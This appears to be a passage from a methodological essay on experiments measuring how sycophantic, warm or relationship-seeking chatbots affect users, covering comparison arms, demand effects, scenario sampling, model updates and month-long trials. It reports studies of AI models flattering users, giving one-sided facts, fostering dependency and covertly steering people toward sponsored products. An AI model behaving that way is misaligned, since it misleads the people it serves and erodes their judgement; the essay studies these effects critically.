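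Ibrahim and colleagues did have a neutral arm, and in a further experiment with 1,099 people they tested whether one conversation about a conflict made participants blame the other person more. The sycophantic AI did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking compared with the neutral one. This gives some reason to suspect that criticism accounts for a good part of the earlier effect, but it is far from conclusive, because people can blame someone else without feeling in the right themselves, and vice versa.

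The same sycophantic model can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on what the researchers compare it with. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging AI, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Sycophantic AI compared with | Question |
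|---|---|
| A critical AI | Does it matter which side the AI takes? |
| A neutral AI | What does affirmation add to an impartial discussion? |
| A default model | Would users be affected differently by a more sycophantic product than the current one? |
| An AI chat about something else | What does discussing this subject with the AI do? |
| No AI | What does using the AI at all do? |

A small difference from a default model is easy to misread, even though the default seems the natural comparison for a company. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, the conversation histories from their live chat and had them write the next reply. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the experimental sycophantic model did, though the histories included the experimental models' earlier replies, which may have influenced the new ones. If the result is right, the sycophantic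 arm was a realistic imitation of products at the time, and a trial comparing it with the default would have found little difference, because people in both arms would have been talking to a sycophantic model.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers. A default GPT model hindered discovery and inflated confidence, and so did a model that followed an explicit strategy of confirming the user's guesses. These effects were visible only in comparison with a third condition, in which people saw random examples that fitted the true rule. The default chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment also resembled the affirming one.

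In the three-week study, the control group had no AI and completed only the first and last surveys, while everyone else had twelve conversations about personal problems. A difference between the groups could come from the AI's replies or from spending three weeks putting one's problems into words. Giving the control group a writing task would separate the two explanations.

### The better arm is not an aligned assistant

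It would be a mistake for a developer to release the "nonsycophantic" model just because people were more willing to apologise after talking to it. An honest adviser tells people when they were wrong and when they were right, but the model in the live chat had instructions only to tell them when they were wrong.

The vignettes have a related limitation. Every poster was in the wrong, at least in the forum's judgement, so the critical reply was also the correct one. Consider three advisers and the two situations in which a user may ask for a verdict:

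| Adviser | User was in the wrong | User was in the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always affirms | Misleads | Correct |
| Always criticises | Correct | Misleads |
| Honest | Correct | Correct |

An experiment confined to the first column cannot distinguish an honest adviser from one that always criticises. It also needs users who have done nothing wrong. Willingness to repair is a good outcome only for users who have something to repair, so the honest adviser should leave these users less inclined to apologise than the critical one does.

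Ibrahim and colleagues also wrote their conversation prompts around actions that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because uncritical validation could do damage in those cases. This makes sense for a study of harm, but it means that their results cover sycophancy where it is most likely to matter and are less informative about ordinary conversations, in which the user is often right.

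The "good" arm in these experiments is usually a commercial model with a special prompt that nobody uses outside the laboratory. A difference between the arms is evidence that, other things being equal, more of a behaviour leads to more of some outcome. It doesn't show that the model in the better arm is honest, or that it behaves well on subjects the study did not cover. To support a claim about a particular assistant, researchers would have to make that assistant one of the arms, with the prompt and settings its users get.

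Still, the contrast gives developers a reason to measure how often their own models affirm people who are in the wrong.

### Which part of sycophancy has the effect?

Sycophancy can combine several behaviours. A chatbot that sides with a user may praise her, agree with her conclusion, and give only the facts that support it. A developer who wants to reduce the harm needs to know which of these behaviours to remove.

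Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this with political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which validated their view, questioned it, or had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

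Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence, empathy and other traits.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some sycophantic chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the user. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme and more certain, and validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the conversation.

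This is more useful to a developer than the overall effect. Removing the compliments would probably make the chatbot less enjoyable without reducing polarisation much, and a test that counts compliments could miss the part that changes people's minds. A chatbot can present one-sided facts in a neutral tone, and all of them can be true. The separation may not be complete, however, because a reply with facts contains more information than one without, and people may find it more impressive for that reason too.

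*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, separated what a chatbot says from how it says it. In the study, 224 people discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose this topic because opinions in a preliminary survey were fairly evenly divided. The chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or consistently gave both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. All four versions drew on the same collection of information about driverless cars.

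The effect of agreement on how authentic the chatbot seemed depended on its manner (p = 0.033). Average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

| Manner | Adapts to the user | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found agreement insincere when it came with praise, but they found agreement in a neutral tone more sincere than a balanced reply. Sun and Wang conclude that a neutral, adaptive chatbot could lead people to trust it too much. Similarly, in the first vignette study by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points in the machine-like style but hardly at all in the warm style.

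Three features of the CHI study weaken this interpretation. The first concerns the prompts. The complimentary versions were instructed to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right!" even when they were supposed to give both sides. Such phrases express agreement as well as praise, so the two factors overlap. The neutral versions were also more formal, as the researchers acknowledge.

The manipulation check is also puzzling. In a pretest, people rated the complimentary versions 0.70 points higher than the neutral ones on items such as "warm" and "complimentary". In the main study, the difference was only 0.16 points (4.97 and 4.81). Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but with their reported standard errors of 0.11 for each average, it could easily arise by chance. At least one of these figures is probably a misprint. If the averages are correct, participants barely noticed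 the difference in manner that is supposed to explain the result.

One of the three items that measured authenticity asked whether the chatbot was "pretending something just to please its users", which is close to asking whether it was sycophantic. A low score for the version that praised and agreed with everyone therefore partly confirms that people recognised what the researchers had built. The conclusion about trust is less direct than the one about authenticity. It comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, but the researchers did not randomise how authentic the chatbot seemed. People who trusted it for other reasons may have called it authentic as a result.

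### Participants who guess the hypothesis

Demand effects occur when participants work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. The vignette experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem particularly prone to them. Participants read a reply saying that they were, or were not, in the wrong, wrote a message explaining why they were "in the right or in the wrong", and then rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been. Someone with no strong view could repeat the reply's verdict. Because participants were playing a character, some may also have been estimating how the character would feel after such a reply.

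Several facts suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Each participant saw only one version, so they could not compare the two. The effect was smaller but still present when people discussed their own conflicts for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of people in the nonsycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number, but the verdict participants had just read could have influenced both in the same way.

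People also showed little sign of noticing that the sycophantic model was not objective. In written reflections, 7% of those who had used it spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used the critical model. This is weak evidence, because most people did not mention whether the model was objective.

Participants sometimes notice the behaviour being tested. Sun and Wang made the differences between their chatbots as large as they could, and 26 of the people who talked to the version that both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it, including one who compared it to a "yes man". Real users notice flattery too, so these reactions don't occur only in the laboratory, but they may be more common with an exaggerated version than with a product refined on millions of users. An experimenter who exaggerates a behaviour to make its effect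 easier to detect can therefore end up measuring participants' suspicion instead of that effect.

Suspicion about a study's purpose may also differ between conditions. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased. A participant whose chatbot contradicts everything is more likely to wonder what the study is about, and random assignment does not prevent this because the suspicion arises after participants are assigned. The purpose is even easier to guess when everyone tries every version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people choose between three styles, each person talked to all three in turn, labelled A, B and C. This design suits a question about preference, but it would be a poor way to test how sycophancy affects judgement.

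Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing, and see whether the effect holds among those who guessed wrong. This check is rough, because people who guess correctly may differ from the rest in other ways, and the condition itself may affect who guesses correctly. It is better to measure an outcome that doesn't repeat the chatbot's words. For the live chat, researchers could have asked participants two weeks later whether they had contacted the other person.

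A more direct method is to induce the demand effect. The researchers tell some randomly chosen participants that they expect people who use this chatbot to feel more in the right, tell others that they expect the reverse, and tell the rest nothing. A vague guess about the hypothesis should influence ratings less than an explicit statement of it. So if these statements move ratings by only 0.2 points in either direction, guessing could hardly account for an effect of 1.03 points. If they move ratings by a whole point, the researchers need a different outcome measure.

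## How is a study controlled when the system's answers vary?

Two people assigned to the same frank assistant will not read the same words. A language model writes its reply by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. People also phrase their questions differently, and models can be sensitive to trivial differences. Lin (2027) reports in *From Prompts to Constructs* that changes such as extra spaces or altered punctuation have shifted models' accuracy on tests by up to 76 percentage points. Each reply then influences what the user writes next, so the conversations drift apart.

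Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment on incivility in which a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned the rude chatbot. The therapist defuses the rudeness within a few turns. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Both count as part of the uncivil condition, but anyone reading the transcripts would say that only the troll had an uncivil conversation.

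### What the average effect means

What researchers assign in such an experiment is a policy, a rule that turns the conversation so far into probabilities for the next message:

A_t ~ π(· | H_t),

where H_t is the conversation up to turn t, A_t the model's next message and π the policy. The policy covers the model, its settings and its system prompt. The average effect of one policy compared with another,

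E[Y(π₁)] - E[Y(π₂)],

averages over people and over all the conversations each of them might have had. Random assignment is enough to estimate it, however much the conversations vary. It tells a developer what would happen if the company released one system instead of the other.

The effect of being assigned a frank assistant is not the same as the effect of having a frank conversation. If the assistant softens its tone whenever a user becomes defensive, a small average effect could mean either that frankness does little or that the people who most needed it received hardly any.

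Comparing users whom the assistant openly criticised with those it did not can mislead, because a user's character may affect both whether the assistant criticises them and what they do afterwards. Suppose that 100 people talk to a frank assistant about a quarrel. Half are self-critical by nature, and 80% of them will later apologise whatever the assistant says. The other half are defensive, and 20% of them will apologise. The assistant criticises 40 of the 50 self-critical people, because they volunteer their faults, but only 10 of the 50 defensive people. Of the 50 people it criticised, 34 apologise (32 + 2). Of the 50 it did not, 16 apologise (8 + 8). The apology rate is therefore 68% among those criticised and 32% among the rest, even though the criticism had no effect on anyone.

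Users were randomly assigned to the frank assistant, but what it said to them depended partly on what they said to it. In principle, researchers could compare users whose transcripts were identical up to the moment of criticism. If the model receives only the text, any differences in its next message are then due to chance. But hardly any transcripts match after a few turns, so researchers have to adjust for rough summaries of the conversation instead. Fresh and Shin argue that these summaries can miss differences in users' beliefs or engagement.

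Randomising the message itself is safer. At the fourth turn, for example, the software could have the model write two replies, one with a criticism and one without, and send one at random. This would estimate the effect of a criticism at that point, although the critical reply might also be longer or colder.

### Scenarios are a sample too

*Compared to What?* (2026) draws on the causal inference literature to describe three options for researchers when a treatment comes in many versions. They can define the treatment so narrowly that the remaining differences do not matter, vary it systematically and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. The quality of that average depends on the sample of versions, and many studies use very few.

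With n participants and k shared scenarios or ready-made replies, the variance of an estimated average is roughly

a/n + b/k,

where a reflects differences between people and b differences between scenarios. Take the trial invented earlier, in which 200 people used a frank or a flattering chatbot and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. For a difference between two equal groups, a is 4 × 15², or 900. Now suppose that participants read ready-made quarrels instead of discussing their own, with each quarrel appearing equally often in both conditions. If the true effect of frankness varies from quarrel to quarrel with a standard deviation of 6 points, b is 36.

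| Participants | Scenarios | Variance | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 | ±7.2 points |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.45 + 9 = 9.45 | ±6.0 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.045 + 9 = 9.045 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 | ±4.6 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 | ±2.3 |

With four scenarios, even 20,000 people could not distinguish an average effect of 5 points from zero. With forty, 200 people could just about do it. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same point about psychology experiments in general: the number of stimuli limits a study's power even if the number of participants is infinite. (The true margins for four scenarios are wider still, because researchers have to estimate the variation between scenarios from only four of them.)

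A study that left out the second term would report a margin of ±0.4 points for the 20,000 people. That margin would be correct for a claim about those four quarrels, but hardly anyone wants to make a claim that narrow. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) says researchers should allow for variation between stimuli whenever they could have used different ones, even if they did not draw the stimuli at random. This applies to vignette experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues, in which each participant read about one of the same four disputes.

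Live chats have an advantage if every participant brings their own quarrel, because the number of scenarios then grows with the number of people. But everyone in a condition usually gets the same system prompt, which is only one of many ways to tell a model to be frank. k is then 1 for prompts, so the data cannot show how much the wording matters.

The scenarios also need to differ enough from one another. Lin gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Forty variants would provide little evidence about loyalty or care. According to *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), research on responses to media has long put much effort into sampling people and far too little into sampling the media they respond to.

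### Many ratings from few people

Researchers can economise on recruitment by asking each person for several ratings. Because one person's ratings tend to resemble one another, they carry less information than the same number of ratings from different people. If each person gives m ratings with a correlation of r between them, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

1 + (m - 1)r.

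Suppose 100 people each rate 20 replies, and the correlation between ratings by the same person, r, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 2,000 ratings carry as much information as about 300 independent ones. Treating all 2,000 as independent would give a standard error 2.6 times too small. Collecting 200 ratings from each person would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only to about 330. A high correlation helps, however, if everyone rates both versions of a system, because each person's general generosity then cancels out of the comparison.

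More raters can help too. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate machine-written text, and found that a common design, with three ratings for each of 100 texts, was too small to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mixed-effects models handle variation between people and between scenarios together. For person i and scenario j, such a model might be

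score = μ + δc + u_i + w_j + s_j c + e,

where c is 1 for the frank version and 0 for the flattering one. The average effect is δ. The term u_i is how high this person tends to score, w_j how high people tend to score on this scenario, s_j how far the effect in this scenario departs from the average, and e everything else. The model estimates how much each term varies and takes this into account in the uncertainty about δ. Leaving out s_j amounts to assuming that frankness works equally well in every quarrel, which removes b/k from the calculation.

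*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) included a term for each participant, because 1,523 participants gave 6,072 observations on different topics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) allowed each political issue its own starting level, then repeated the analysis leaving out one issue at a time. These repeat analyses would show whether a result depended on a single issue, but they do not widen the margin of error to account for the small number of issues.

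### When a model error looks like a design fault

Some of the variations in a model's replies are failures, and participants do not always know what has failed. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked back on four of their own laboratory studies, two of voice assistants in cars and two of image generators for designers.

In one of the car studies, 21 people asked an assistant about things on the car's display, such as a lake on the map, and then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use. Interviews showed that their scores often reflected slow replies and hallucinations (plausible but false statements) rather than the interface's design. A team that had only the scores might have redesigned a display that already worked well.

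Separating the sessions with hallucinations from the others helped the researchers interpret the scores, but it again sorted conversations by what the model happened to output. People who asked harder questions may have received more false answers and also found the display more difficult.

Park and colleagues describe five challenges and propose a guideline for each:

| Challenge | Example from their studies | Guideline |
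|---|---|---|
| Participants fall back on familiar habits | Designers typed prompts although they could also draw | Prepare people for varying output and let them practise |
| Realism conflicts with control | Working prototypes were slow and gave unexpected replies | Choose how realistic the prototype is according to the study's goal |
| Users cannot tell whether the system understood them | Drivers repeated commands while they waited | Show how the system interpreted the input |
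| Usability questionnaires assume consistent behaviour | Hallucinations lowered usability scores | Add questions about trust and intent, and interview people |
| The source of a fault is unclear | An irrelevant image could be due to the drawing tool or the model | Plan for failures, and label them in the logs |

The guidelines come from the researchers' reflections on small studies, and nobody has tested whether following them produces better results. They were written for usability research, and some need care when a study tests a claim about alignment. Warning participants that an assistant's answers vary could make them more sceptical, which is a problem if the study measures trust or reliance. If participants are allowed to retry after a failed reply, the same rule has to apply in every condition.

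### Fixed replies and hidden operators

Researchers can remove the variation by using pre-generated replies, as in vignette experiments, and can check them for errors beforehand. But a single reply may not represent the range of what the model could have written. If a flattering reply happens to be unusually persuasive, adding participants will not correct the resulting bias. Generating several replies for each scenario and assigning them at random reduces the effect of any one unusual reply.

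Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, has a similar drawback. At a temperature of zero, the model should choose the most likely word each time, so participants see only one of the replies that real users might get. Participants' conversations still diverge because they write different things.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human operator plays the AI. The operator can respond to each participant and can follow rules that no existing model follows reliably. However, operators are slow, and Park and colleagues note that they may lack expertise in the subject. They can also change their behaviour with experience, and they usually know which condition they are performing. The larger problem is that participants are responding to a human following a script. The results can show, for example, how users would react to an assistant that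 admitted its mistakes, but not whether any assistant does so.

Researchers can also narrow the variation without eliminating it. In one of the car studies, adding examples of navigation requests to the model's instructions reduced hallucinations. In one of the image studies, the team constrained the model more tightly for tasks with a set goal than for open-ended ones.

Fixed replies work well for testing a claim about a particular kind of reply. For a claim about an assistant, it seems better to use the live system and recruit enough people to average over the variation in its answers.

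### When the model changes during the study

All this assumes that the policy stays the same from the first participant to the last. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how access to AI affects people's performance. One had noticed that a publicly available model with an unchanged name was refusing more requests than before, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Companies may also change the safety filters, tools or system prompt around a model without announcing it.

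If an update to the system reaches both conditions at the same time, the comparison between them remains fair, but it describes a system that changed during the study. An update that reaches them unequally is more damaging. For example, a team that held its frank conversations in September and its flattering ones in November could not separate the effect of frankness from the effect of an October update. Running both conditions throughout the study prevents this and lets the team check whether the effect of frankness differed before and after the update.

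Memory shared between users is a further problem, because the system might take an argument that worked on earlier participants and try it on later ones. The control group can change too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the control group may start using a newly released model outside the study.

Researchers can often avoid updates by requesting a fixed, dated version of a commercial model. Once the company retires that version, nobody can repeat the experiment with the same system, and repeating it with a new model is slow and expensive. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that reviewers may ask why a team did not try another model, even though a human trial can't be rerun as easily as a benchmark.

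Many results are out of date by the time they appear. The medical advice trial by Bean and colleagues came out more than a year after its last participant had finished. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, during which developers launched four new frontier models. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, or continuously, with new participants using each new model. It says adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants, though each extra condition leaves fewer people in the others. The proposal is meant for releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening a model's safeguards after a bad result.

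### Open weights or a commercial product?

If a model has open weights, anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour. As long as someone keeps a copy, other researchers can run the identical model years later, provided they also have the prompts, settings and software. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking models used an open-weights model.

The disadvantage is that an open model may not be the one people use. A commercial product combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations, which can all affect how it responds to people. Even the version a company offers to programmers may lack some of these. Researchers therefore need to test the product itself to support a claim about it, but open weights make it easier to test and repeat a claim about a behaviour such as flattery. A study could also include both. If a later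 team repeated the open-weight condition and got a different result, it would know that people or circumstances had changed, since the model had not.

The experts suggested that companies could make replication easier by guaranteeing a fixed version of a system for the length of a study, labelling every change, and keeping old versions available to researchers through secure access.

Until then, a detailed record is the best substitute. Drawing on the recommendations of *Principles and Guidelines* and of Park and colleagues, a team should log and report:

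- the exact model version and the date of every conversation;
- the full system prompt, the sampling settings, and any tools, filters or memory;
- every message on both sides, with timings;
- delays, refusals, failed replies and known false statements, including what participants did next;
- the interface, and what participants knew about the system;
- the number of scenarios and the reasons for choosing them;
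- the averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and how strongly repeated ratings were correlated;
- any change to the system during the study, with the results before and after it.

### Does a finding transfer to the next model?

The finding that flattery makes users surer of themselves depends on how much the model flatters and how people respond to it. A developer can measure a new model's flattery within hours, for example by having it continue conversations saved from the original study. People's responses probably change more slowly, but they do change. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models.

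A finding is most likely to transfer to a new model if that model behaves in a similar way, about as often, towards similar users. It is least likely to transfer if the new model's behaviour goes beyond anything the participants experienced. For example, a trial in which a model gave clumsy compliments is a poor guide to how people would respond to one that flatters them by asking admiring questions.

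Testing several models gives some idea of how much an effect varies between them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models tried to steer people towards sponsored products. Whenever the models were told to persuade, people chose sponsored products well above the 20% of the time expected by chance, and this held for all five models. When the persuasion was meant to be subtle, the estimates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across models. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction, but this is not evidence that the models were equally persuasive. A sixth model would probably show an effect in the same direction, but its size is much less certain. A study of a single model has k = 1 for models as well as for prompts, so it cannot estimate this variation.

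The most direct test is to run the old and new models side by side while both are available, each with its own comparison condition, but this takes many participants. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the rule of thumb that detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times the sample needed to detect one effect of the same size. The invented 5-point effect needed about 300 people in all, so a team would need about 1,200 for a good chance of detecting that it had disappeared in the new model, and about 4,800 to detect that it had halved. Few developers will do this for every release. A reasonable compromise is to measure the behaviour in each new model and repeat the human trial if the behaviour has changed substantially or the last trial is so old that users may have changed.

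## Do first reactions predict the effects of weeks of use?

Most experiments on AI behaviour end after one conversation, and developers train their models largely on equally quick judgements. But many people talk to an assistant every day, and over several weeks they may tire of its manner, become attached to it, or learn when to ignore it. Several teams have therefore randomly assigned people to different AI systems, or to none, and followed them for up to four weeks.

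### Five doses of warmth

The most detailed results come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They studied "relationship-seeking" models, which joke, express emotions, claim to have had human experiences and reveal more and more about themselves.

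The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, v, which they added to the activations of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They trained it on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply (r₊) with a relationship-avoiding one (r₋) to the same message, q. Training adjusts v to minimise

-log σ( dβ [ log π(r₊|q, dv)/π(r₊|q) - log π(r₋|q, dv)/π(r₋|q) ] ),

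where π(r|q, dv) is the probability of a reply after adding dv to the activations, and d is randomly either 1 or -1. This resembles the formula for preference fine-tuning, but training changes only the vector and leaves the model alone. When d is 1, adding the vector has to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely. When d is -1, subtracting it has to favour the relationship-avoiding reply. One vector can therefore make the model warmer or colder. The researchers multiplied it by a strength λ of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gave them five versions from cold and formal to very warm.

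They first checked these doses on 297 people, who rated ready-made and live conversations on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend". The ratings rose linearly with λ, while ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models with only a prompt. The unsteered model (λ = 0) changed as easily as the prompt-only models, so the main analysis compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

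However, the vector that changed relationship-seeking also changed sycophancy. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = -1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Flattery could therefore have caused some of the effects.

### How the appeal changed

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional issues or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later.

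After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. On average over the month, they found the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. More warmth was not always better. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

rating = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³ + other terms,

and found a positive β₁ and negative β₂ and β₃. Ratings rose from the cold versions to a peak around λ = 0.5, then fell. (With only five doses, the exact position of the peak is uncertain.) A trial comparing only the default model with the warmest version could have missed most of this.

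The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, below the peak, so a company that made such a model slightly warmer could expect users to like it more.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) describes habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, as a common problem for technologies meant to change people's behaviour. Habituation to warmth accounts for about half of the change here, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. A developer relying on first impressions would therefore have overrated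 the warm versions and underrated the cold ones.

Helpfulness ratings showed no such shift between the versions, so a first reaction can be a reasonable guide to some qualities. People's standards may have changed rather than their enjoyment. Each participant used only one version, and someone who talks to the same reserved model for a month may start judging it by what they have come to expect. Letting participants try the other version at the end would help separate these explanations.

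### "Liking" and "wanting"

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting can also diverge when people use AI. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model, and wanting mainly by "separation distress", how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

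| Outcome (0–100) | Warm minus cold versions, average | Difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Grew |

Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and more steeply for the warmer ones (p = 0.045). At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Liking and wanting therefore moved in different directions, but it is less clear that people were becoming dependent. The rise in distress came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad that something is ending without having craved it beforehand.

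The researchers therefore added a behavioural test. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. After the month, 44% accepted, compared with roughly 28% after a single session (an odds ratio of 2.02). But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because the coldest version also received many goodbyes. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

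Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23.0% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one raises the share of people who show this pattern by about four percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. Showing the pattern does not mean that a person is addicted, because the main classification counts any rise or fall, however small. The test was also one-sided (p = 0.025).

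Something similar may happen outside experiments. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their ratings of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive attitudes to AI declined. Their negative attitudes declined too, so they may just have been getting used to AI. The study also had no comparison group, and AI products changed considerably in that time.

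### Well-being after a month

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The warm versions had no detectable effect on social health (0.04 standard deviations, interval -0.02 to 0.10) or emotional health. Participants' mood improved during conversations, but this improvement faded over the month.

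These results compare warm AI with cold AI, so they do not show how a month of using AI compares with not using it. To examine that, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long trial with the single-session one. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had used the AI once, by 0.09 standard deviations. The interval printed for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is probably a misprint, because it is not centred on 0.09. People who had discussed emotional issues were no better or worse off.

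This comparison is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Within the month-long trial, however, participants were randomly assigned to discuss either emotions or politics. The small disadvantage of emotional conversations, 0.06 standard deviations, is therefore an experimental result, although participants picked their own topics from a menu within each area. Together, the figures suggest that the political debates helped a little and that the emotional conversations did not help.

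The trials also differed in timing. The month-long participants answered the final questions straight after their last conversation, and the single-session participants about a month after theirs. After four weeks, the warm versions had strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, whereas the single session had no significant effect. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated interaction. But a single conversation might have had the same effect on the day, which then wore off before participants answered the final questions.

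### Three weeks of sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues began with short experiments. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26). If these first reactions lasted, regular users might start to avoid the people close to them.

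The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 vs 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20, adjusted p = 0.022), but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = -0.03, adjusted p = 0.719). Results from the single conversation had suggested the change in attitude but predicted behaviour poorly.

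The evidence for lower satisfaction has some weaknesses. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, not one of their four main ones. The sycophantic AI did not differ significantly from the neutral one on three of those four: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. On the fourth, people's preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic AI, on a 7-point scale. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70, the two groups' average satisfaction, does not show that satisfaction fell in either group, although the paper's title says that human interaction becomes less satisfying "over time". Participants without AI did not complete the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so their answers cannot be used to check whether it fell.

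Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, with the largest increase in the sycophantic condition. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this feeling declined. The two studies used different models, behaviours and topics, and either result could depend on any of these. The appeal of agreeable AI may therefore not wear off in every case.

In the separate choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles of AI. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so people chose on first impressions. The study did not track whether they stayed with their choice, and participants in the three-week trial could not switch styles. Together, the two studies therefore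 do not show how people fare with the AI they would have chosen.

### Testing the mediation claims

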